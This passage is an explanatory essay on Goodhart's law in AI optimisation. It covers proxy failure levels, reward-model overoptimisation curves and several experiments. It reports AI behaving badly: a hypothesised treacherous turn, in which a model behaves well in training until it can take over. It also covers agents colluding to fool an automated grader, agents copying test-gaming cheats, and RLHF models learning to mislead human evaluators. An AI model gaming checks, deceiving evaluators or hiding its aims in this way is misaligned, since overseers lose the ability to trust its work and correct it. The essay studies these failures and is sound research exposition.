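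*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot locate the turning point beforehand, because they have no formula for V and so cannot measure the tail of U − V. The example with right and wrong answers supports this, since two reward models of nearly equal accuracy had turning points of 7 and 3,000. Developers can sometimes estimate the turning point better where they can check V directly, as with mathematics problems that have known answers, but the result may not carry over to other tasks.

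The paper also argues that for general-purpose AI, harm from continued optimisation is a plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. The theorems give this claim weaker support because, as the paper acknowledges, they cover only particular families of distributions, some of which lead to unlimited gains. For independent errors, they rule out a result worse than random choice. The case for harm as the default therefore rests mainly on how errors depend on V in real systems, which the theorems have to assume.

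## What changes when other agents, or mistaken ideas about causes, are involved?

At levels one and two, nobody intends the proxy to fail. At level three, another agent has its own goal, W, which competes with V, usually because both need the same resources, such as time or money. Once somebody selects for high U, this agent gains if the options with high U also have high W. Those options will then tend to have low V.

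*The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* gives the example of a firm that rewards programmers for writing many lines of code. The firm wants a working product (V) but counts lines (U). One programmer wants to be paid to slack off all day (W), so they write a script that generates random lines that do nothing.

Suppose the firm has 100 programmers, and 99 of them write 25 useful lines an hour. These 99 differ only in the hours they work, which are spread evenly from 0 to 8 a day, so their daily counts are spread evenly from 0 to 200. The last programmer does nothing all day while a script produces 201 useless lines. If V is hours of useful work and W is hours of idleness, then V + W = 8 for everyone.

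The correlation between U and V is still 0.94 across all 100 programmers, but it is −0.4 among the ten with the highest counts, so the correlation between U and W among those ten is +0.4. The programmer with the highest count has a V of zero. To get this result, the programmer only had to change the relationship between lines and work at the top, where the firm was going to look, and could leave it unchanged among the other 99.

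In the remainder and disk examples at level two, the correlation across all options was weak evidence about the extremes. At level three, an adversary can exploit that gap. But in the remainder example, one option in 1,001 was bad, however anyone searched. Here the bad option exists because the firm rewards high counts, and if using the script earns a programmer a bonus this month, several may use it next month.

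The other agent can benefit without altering any scores. In a simplified version of a model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the error X and the agent's goal W are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The agent moves first and removes every option where X and W differ. The remaining options are still evenly split between a W of +1 and a W of −1, so the agent has gained nothing yet. But the firm then selects for high U, which favours options with an X of +1, and all of these now have a W of +1.

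In both examples the agent has to know what U is. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore suggests keeping the proxy secret, for instance by not telling employees which measures count, but describes this as unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary.

### Why level three is closest to Goodhart's original remark

In May 1971 the Bank of England proposed replacing direct controls on the banking system with market mechanisms such as changes in interest rates. Goodhart calls this a decisive break in *Competition and Credit Control*. The Bank's economists had been estimating how much money people would want to hold, and one economist concluded that the equations were accurate enough to guide monetary policy. Hacche then re-examined that finding in light of more recent experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

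*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes Goodhart as explaining that such breakdowns happened because past relationships depended on the policy the authorities were pursuing at the time. Banks and borrowers make their decisions under a particular set of rules, so when the rules change, their decisions and the resulting statistics change too. Here, V is low inflation, U is the growth of some measure of money, and W is whatever the banks and their customers want, such as profit or cheap credit. They needn't be hostile to low inflation. If a rule restricts one kind of deposit, for example, a bank may offer a similar product that the official measure does not count.

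Level three may not explain everything that happened. Goodhart mentions the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74. Level one may also have contributed, because each central bank tended to choose the measure with the most stable record, and the best record among several is usually partly luck. Level one could explain why the chosen measures deteriorated most, but not why they would end up less reliable than the others.

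Decades later, Goodhart helped turn the remark into a formal model. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistician fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data and publishes it, as a lender might publish a credit-scoring formula. People then manipulate their inputs to raise their predicted outcome. Suppose the rule gives an input a weight β, and shifting that input by a costs (c/2)a². A person gains βa, so the best shift is β/c. This biases the prediction upward by β²/c and costs the person half that amount. Doubling the weight on an input therefore quadruples the bias, and a rule that relies on a few heavily weighted inputs leads to more manipulation than one that spreads its weights.

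In this model, everyone shifts their input by the same amount, so the ranking does not change, and the statistician can restore accuracy by subtracting β²/c from every prediction. People still bear the cost of manipulation, because anyone who stopped would get a prediction that was too low. The correction works only because that cost is the same for everyone and the statistician knows it. Hennessy and Goodhart note that in related work by Frankel and Kartik, where people differ, no correction removes the bias completely. The programmers are an extreme case of such differences, since only one of them wrote a script.

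### Two harder cases

Garrabrant applies level three to two cases in which the adversary is one of the options under selection. In a *treacherous turn*, an AI behaves well until it has enough power to stop behaving well. V is the AI doing what people want forever, U is the AI doing what they want during training, when it could not take over, and W is whatever the AI would do with the universe. An AI that shares its developers' goals and one that is biding its time could both get the highest possible U, so stricter selection for good behaviour wouldn't separate them.

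This case assumes that training has produced a system with its own goal for what happens after training. The system must also understand that behaving well now will bring it power later, and be able to tell when it has that power. An AI that often misjudged whether it had that power would sometimes misbehave in training, where its developers could see it.

The other case is the *universal prior*, an idealised prediction method. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis, and gives shorter programs more weight. V is predicting well forever, and U is predicting well so far. Some hypotheses might predict well for a while in order to gain influence, then use a later prediction to manipulate the world (W).

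A program can only have such a purpose if it contains something like an agent, such as an intelligent inhabitant of a world it simulates. The inhabitants would have to work out that somebody was using their program to make predictions, and how that person would respond to them. The program would also have to be short enough to get significant weight compared with hypotheses without such a purpose. No computer can run the universal prior in full, so this possibility matters in practice only if real learning systems can also contain hypotheses with goals.

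### When is a trained model the other agent?

Suppose a developer trains a language model to maximise a score, U, and it learns to write replies that exploit errors in the scoring. Training favoured whatever raised U, which explains the result without a third quantity, W. The model is therefore a neutral optimiser in Yudkowsky's sense, even if its replies look cunning.

Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" only when a model actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to do it, and they warned that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable ones. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, requires that the opponent have a model of its victim and use it to pick out cases where the victim judges badly.

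At level three, the agent must both understand the evaluator and have a goal that it would still pursue if U no longer counted. Understanding alone is not enough, because a neutral optimiser could also use it to raise U. The difference matters when a developer fixes an error in the scoring, because an adversary then has a reason to look for another way of raising U and hide it, while a neutral optimiser may or may not come across one.

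Some recent agent behaviour is hard to classify. OpenAI tested a large number of agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), an independent investigation found that around 1,200 agents had cheated together, dividing up the work of learning how to trick the automated evaluator. They were therefore studying their victim, as Manheim requires. But one agent also seems to have been persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail individually. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that, but one trying to raise the whole group's score might.

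### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents a proxy that was wrong by design. Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. U was passing the visible tests, and V was following these instructions. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

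When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. As with the monetary targets, announcing the measure was enough to change behaviour. Of the agents who worked alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the sentence.

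Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

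Agents that pick up cheating outside an experiment may already have been looking for a way to cheat. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about the agents that found a message board full of exploits. Vaid's design removes this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply supply a method that works. The experiments support both.

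- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code in the record was the same. This points to permission.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. This points to method.
- A working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so a method alone had some effect.

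Neither explanation involves a W. The agents had fixed weights, so nothing in the experiment trained them to cheat, and they needed no aim beyond getting their work accepted. The teammate who supplied the cheat was not an adversary either. In most experiments Vaid had planted the code, and a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it).

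One result suggests that some agents were trying to do what the user wanted. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, though only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent aiming only for acceptance would have had little reason to copy less, since acceptance still depended on the faulty test.

Vaid's experiments therefore show part of level three, in which agents changed their behaviour once they knew the proxy, and the proxy stopped measuring what it was meant to. They don't show that the agents had a competing goal. They also don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, because honest work could never pass in these experiments.

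Other agents can also protect V. In Vaid's experiments, a teammate's warning in the team chat greatly reduced cheating if it came before the check had accepted the cheat. When the warning came after acceptance, 82% still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures. A way to fool the grader spread through the group within hours, and some agents responded by auditing the false proofs, alerting others and proposing repairs to the checking.

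### Causal Goodhart

Code that recognises a test raises the score without improving the program. This is *causal Goodhart*, the mechanism missing from the three levels. It occurs when U and V are correlated, but someone raises U through a causal path that does not include V.

Suppose a basketball coach notices that players score two more points a game for each extra inch of height. If the coach recruits players who are three inches taller, they will each average about six more points a game. If the coach instead gives the current players three-inch heels, their measured height will rise by the same amount, but they will slow down and hurt their feet.

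The statistics are the same in both cases, and the coach has read them correctly. But they describe players who happen to be tall, and say nothing about what follows from making someone measure taller. Statisticians write the two averages as

E[V | U = u] and E[V | do(U = u)].

The average true value V among options whose proxy score U is u can differ from the average V if somebody sets the score to u. This can happen whenever V causes U, or something else causes both.

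Steele's example of Goodhart's law involves a mistaken idea about causes. Sales of wedding rings may predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is not a coincidence. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart disappears if someone only samples options with a high value of the proxy U and does not intervene to raise it. This holds if nobody has already tampered with the options. If some players in a league are wearing heels, a scout who picks the tallest players will tend to pick them, even without intervening.

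An intervention can also disrupt a relationship that the designer understood perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a company that uses wind speed measurements to decide where to build windmills. If it builds many in one place, the windmills slow the wind.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives no good AI example, and states that most AI systems at the time did not act in settings where the problem would arise. Gao and colleagues later suggested an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. Optimising against that model can then produce longer answers that are no better.

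They describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Random noise affects the score but has no causal connection with V, and on their view answer length may be another feature of this sort. They would expect causal and regressional Goodhart to look alike in their experiments, but the two can behave differently. If a developer draws many answers from an unchanged model and keeps the longest, these will be better than average, because longer answers still tend to be more informative. If training teaches the model to pad its answers, length no longer goes with informativeness. The distinction between sampling and intervening is therefore worth keeping, even if it is hard to see in a graph of scores.

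### Other ways to divide the mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant split causal Goodhart by where someone intervenes. A teacher who changes the grades manipulates the measure directly. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of their scores in two tests, which makes one score less informative about the other. Someone can also intervene on an intermediate step between V and U.

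They divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the person who chose the measure also created the incentive. In a *cobra effect*, that person offers a reward for high U. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The programmer with the script is another example. In *adversarial misalignment*, the other agent already has its own goal and exploits a selection that it knows is coming.

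Manheim's 2018 paper adds failures that involve several agents but no adversary. Fishing fleets in different regions may each take an amount that looks safe locally, but their combined catch destroys the whole fish population. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon once reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Manheim contrasts such *accidental steering* with deliberate exploitation, as when Enron profited from the way electricity markets set prices. A power plant owner who knows how the market calculates prices can time maintenance shutdowns to drive prices up.

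Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* classifies failures by what the designer got wrong about causes. The designer may misunderstand which things affect which (structure), how strongly they do so (function), or how chance enters (randomness). The belief may have been wrong from the start, or it may have become false later, either because conditions changed or because the designer's own action changed them. In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error about structure, extremal Goodhart is an error about function, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when conditions have changed since the designer learned about them.

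This typology is useful for finding the mistaken belief, but it puts an adversary in the same category as a change in the weather, even though only the adversary can respond when the designer corrects the mistake. It also fits level one awkwardly, because it counts something as a failure only if the designer should have acted differently. When scores follow a bell curve and are equally noisy, choosing the highest is still correct, even though the winner's score is too high.

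*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues for dropping regressional Goodhart, because height is still a good measure of a player's ability if taller players are better on average at every height. The post also objects that the adversarial category is too broad, but accepts that defining this category by agents and the others by statistics may be the best option. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

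Manheim's reply suggests a way to reconcile the lists. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart describe how U and V diverge, while adversarial Goodhart describes who makes them diverge and why. The script is an example of both causal and adversarial Goodhart, because it raises the line count without doing any useful work and serves the programmer's own goal.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms overlap, so each needs its own test, and one case may test positive for several. Measuring the chosen option again can show that its high score was due to luck, but it won't detect a script, which will produce 201 lines every time. It also helps to distinguish level two from heavy-tailed noise. V can fall at high scores in both, but if noise is the cause, the new score will usually be much lower.

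The other tests require measuring V directly, at least for a sample of options. Level three is the hardest to test for, because an adversary that recognises the test can behave well until it is over, as in a treacherous turn.

| Mechanism | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional (level one) | Score the chosen options again with fresh, independent errors | The new scores are lower on average |
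| Extremal (level two) | Compare V at moderate and very high U, among options that nobody has altered to raise U | V levels off or falls at very high U, although repeated scores stay high |
| Causal | Raise U directly for some options picked at random | V rises less than the natural correlation predicts, or not at all |
| Adversarial (level three) | Tell some agents, picked at random, what the proxy is; later, stop rewarding it | U becomes a worse guide to V among the agents who know, and they go on pursuing W when U no longer counts |

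## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised?

Most of the tests in the last table require measuring V. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used the score from a large reward model, called the gold reward, in place of V. Their GPT-3 series language models are long out of date, but many later experiments follow the same design.

### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of replies to ordinary instructions and labelled the reply with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept back 10% for checking and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold reward changed.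 They set the gold reward of the unoptimised model to zero.

They plotted the results against KL divergence, using the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, for best-of-n. To derive it, let u be the probability that a random reply scores below a given reply. For a random reply, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of n replies, u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n replies, which equals log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u over these replies is −1/n, which gives the formula.

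The derivation assumes that no two replies have the same score and that no single reply has a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two possible replies, each with probability one half, choosing between them cannot produce a divergence above log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same reply is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long texts.

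### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fitted the gold reward well when they used the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as the measure of distance:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, with different values for each method and each proxy. Near the start, the α term dominates and the gold reward rises, but the β term grows faster and eventually outweighs it.

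For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β),

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (The caption of one of the paper's graphs gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, with a gold reward of βd.

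Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. These are invented values, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The first ten samples bring most of the gain, and the curve is quite flat around its peak, so a developer who drew seven times too many samples would lose only about 5% of the highest gold reward. Halving β would double that reward to 1.6, but reaching it would take 24 million samples instead of 147.

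Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the curve than a close fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning curve is known to be wrong for very small distances, because its slope is infinite at the start.

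OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning could typically reach a similar range, about 10 nats, before the true objective began to fall.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement, but four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

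The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it wrote better replies to begin with. But the larger model was no better at exploiting the proxy, since both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

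A KL penalty didn't help either. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold reward at that divergence unchanged, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Which levels do the curves show?

Gao and colleagues connect α with level one. When V and X follow independent bell curves, the winner's U grows roughly in proportion to √(log n), and so to d. The winner's V is a fixed share of U, so it should also rise in a straight line, but less steeply. The proxy scores did rise roughly in a straight line, so Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that line's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

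Independent bell-curve noise can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds for independent errors that stay within narrow limits, as long as V follows a bell curve. Heavy-tailed errors could make the gold reward rise and then fall, but if they were independent of V, selection could never push the average of V below where it started. The fitted best-of-n curve falls below zero, its starting value, once d exceeds α/β. If real gold rewards follow the curve that far, the errors must depend on V.

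Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to level two. The proxy learned from the original model's replies, but optimisation produces kinds of replies that were rare or absent among them. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, but not at the lengths an optimised model reaches. On this reading, β falls with proxy size because larger proxies score unfamiliar replies more accurately. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since nobody identified the features the proxies scored wrongly.

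Level three lies outside the experiment, because the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Retraining the reward model

If the proxy fails on unfamiliar replies, developers can collect comparisons of the optimised model's replies and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve would imply for this. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

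d · (α − β log d + β log k).

Compared with a single round, retraining over k rounds gains an extra β · d · log k, or 0.69βd for two rounds and 1.39βd for four. β is the only coefficient in this extra gain, so retraining reduces the level-two damage but not the level-one loss.

This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for large k, since it would imply that the gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

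In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million, and a language model of 410 million. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the collapse had disappeared in the versions that restarted from the original language model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

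The best version trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted from the original language model every time. Continuing from the previous round's language model, the approach Gao and colleagues assumed, worked much worse. A language model that had overoptimised in the early rounds didn't recover, even with a better reward model, partly because its replies had become less varied, which left few alternatives for training to reinforce. The simple formula doesn't account for this lasting damage.

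### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

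The proof uses a simplified model with a large stock of possible replies, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each reply suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer knows nothing about the rewards except the results of the M comparisons.

The KL budget limits the gain as follows.

1. Suppose the original model picks from some set of replies with probability q. Making it always pick from that set costs at least log(1/q) nats.
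2. A budget of K nats is therefore enough to restrict the model to the best e^(−K) of its replies, but not to a smaller share.
3. On a bell curve, the best e^(−K) begins at about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean. The full proof shows that the average gain cannot exceed σ√(2K), even for a developer who knows every reply's true reward.

The data impose a separate limit.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt.
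2. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other reply, so the developer can expect only an average reward from it.
3. The most the developer can hope for is to pick the best of the 2pM replies. By the same approximation as for the largest of n errors, its reward is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

Both limits always apply, so the lower one sets the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to it. The developer can compare every pair in a group of √(2M) replies, which takes at most M comparisons and ranks the whole group, and then choose the highest-ranked reply that suits the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the best possible gain is at most about √2 times what this method achieves. Random mistakes in the comparisons change the constants but not the form of the rule.

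K should therefore grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the model move further from its starting point without data to guide it. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples.

This advice covers how fast K should grow, but a developer can't use it to choose a value for K. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is about 8 nats if p is 1% and 3.4 if p is 0.01%. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, which also learns general patterns that carry over from one reply to another. The theory also doesn't predict a fall in V, because the proxy in the proof is the posterior mean, which is perfectly shrunk, so any excess budget is just wasted. A real proxy makes larger mistakes, so the same excess can reduce V.

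To test how the gain depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies to each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself.

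A curve based on log M did almost as well as the one based on √(log M), at 99.0%, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random mistakes. With the larger proxies and error-free comparisons, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage, but the two curves are hard to tell apart over this range. The evidence that the gain grows very slowly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

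The experiments also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer without access to V cannot do. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with full training of the language model to future work.

### An example with five outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model has only five possible outputs.

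| Output | Probability | True reward V | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is accurate for the three common outputs but too high for the two rare ones. A single output drawn at random has an average V of 0.3085.

With best-of-n, the winner is c or something with a lower score only if none of the n draws is d or e. Since c and the outputs below it have a total probability of 0.96, this happens with probability 0.96ⁿ. The same reasoning for the other outputs gives

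average V = 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.995ⁿ + 0.5 · 0.96ⁿ − 0.4 · 0.8ⁿ − 0.5 · 0.5ⁿ.

| Draws n | Average proxy score | Average V | Chance of choosing c | Chance of choosing d or e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 28% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 49% | 48% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 7% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% | 100% |

The first few draws mostly replace a with b or c, which is a real improvement. After eight draws, further draws mostly replace c with d, and then d with e. From 87 draws on, the result is worse than a single random output. The example contains no noise, so this is level two. Training with a KL penalty follows the same pattern. As the penalty weakens, the average V of the best policy under proxy A rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried.

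An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning. Proxy A correctly ranks 94% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the original model, because d and e rarely appear.

Proxy B overrates a, the most common output. It ranks only 21% of such pairs correctly, so a developer would probably notice the problem. With this proxy, V falls from the start, to 0.18 with two draws and 0.05 with four.

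The two proxies also show that KL divergence is a poor measure of danger. With proxy A, best-of-8 moves the model by 1.1 nats and more than doubles V. With proxy B, selection can move the model by at most 0.69 nats, because a already has probability one half, but this is enough to reduce V to zero.

An inaccurate proxy can be harmless, for example when it overrates every output by the same amount. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually make the results worse.

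### Tests that measure V directly

On some tasks, researchers can measure V without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. Their proxy was a formula they wrote themselves, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. V was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

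During training, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while V stayed close to zero, even though the model got much worse at answering questions. On 320 test questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the share of replies with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. V changed little because right answers only slightly outnumbered wrong ones before training, for an average V of 0.10, and there were few answers of either kind afterwards, for an average of 0.035.

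The mechanism resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the system takes resources from whatever the proxy omits. The scarce resource here was space, because replies were limited to 256 tokens while the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Since the model was instructed to put its answer last, the answer was often cut off as replies grew to fill the limit. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid answering, and they suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers.

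They had also designed a score to detect replies that merely looked lawyerly. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and stayed near its maximum, where it no longer distinguished good replies from bad ones. The score depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded.

This was a single training run with a deliberately poor proxy, so it is weak evidence of how often learned reward models fail. Accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints, so there was no stage at which optimising the proxy helped. This is what we would expect from a proxy that was never a good guide to correctness.

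Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used a less extreme proxy. A simulated robot arm considered up to 75 movements at a time, and a second simulation predicted which would be best. The researchers added errors to the predictions, for example by shifting the expected positions of objects, and observed whether the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a simulated human hand.

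Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, choosing among 75 movements instead of taking the first one raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With perfect predictions, it rose to 49.8%. The errors removed about half of the possible gain. More search still helped on average, but it did harm in some groups of tasks. In one group, which Khattar and colleagues picked out because it showed the effect clearly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidate movements rose from 30 to 75.

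They also counted dangerous movements that the second simulation had predicted to be safe. With errors in the positions of objects, and a rule that rejected any movement predicted to be unsafe, the robot chose 95 such movements when it had 5 candidates and 161 when it had 75. The rule can't prevent this, because searching more candidates turns up more movements that are wrongly predicted to be safe.

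### What a gold model cannot show

In most conversations there is no answer key or simulator, and a gold model is only another learned measure, which can be unreliable. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the gold reward rose while the answer got worse. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 chose a reply about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

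If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, the gold reward will not fall when optimisation exploits that mistake, so the experiment will underestimate the damage. Shared mistakes are likely when the models are related. In the 2022 experiment they had the same architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's judgements. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real feedback. A gold model can also err in the other direction, by giving low scores to good replies because they are unusual.

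In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold model with 32 billion parameters that learned to judge short stories from votes on Reddit. On new pairs of human-written stories, it agreed with the voters 79% of the time. They say this doesn't show that the gold model agrees with people about stories written by an optimised model, which are the ones it has to judge in the experiment.

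Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of smaller judge as proxies, one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. But when language models were trained against the judges, those trained against verdict-only judges wrote stories that the gold model rated higher in seven of eight comparisons. As in the five-output example, accuracy on ordinary cases poorly predicted the results of optimisation.

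However, the gold model was also a verdict-only judge from the same model family, trained in the same way as the verdict-only proxies. It may share some of their biases, in which case part of their advantage would come from the choice of gold model. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

A gold model also stays fixed during the experiment, whereas people can be persuaded. Gao and colleagues measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, which they distinguish from the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

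*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used human evaluators to measure the second mismatch. After RLHF, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a text and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. Much of the increase came from accepting wrong answers as right. A gold model that imitated these evaluators perfectly would have recorded their more frequent approval as a rise in V.

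## What does the curse imply for an AI that maximises a learned objective?

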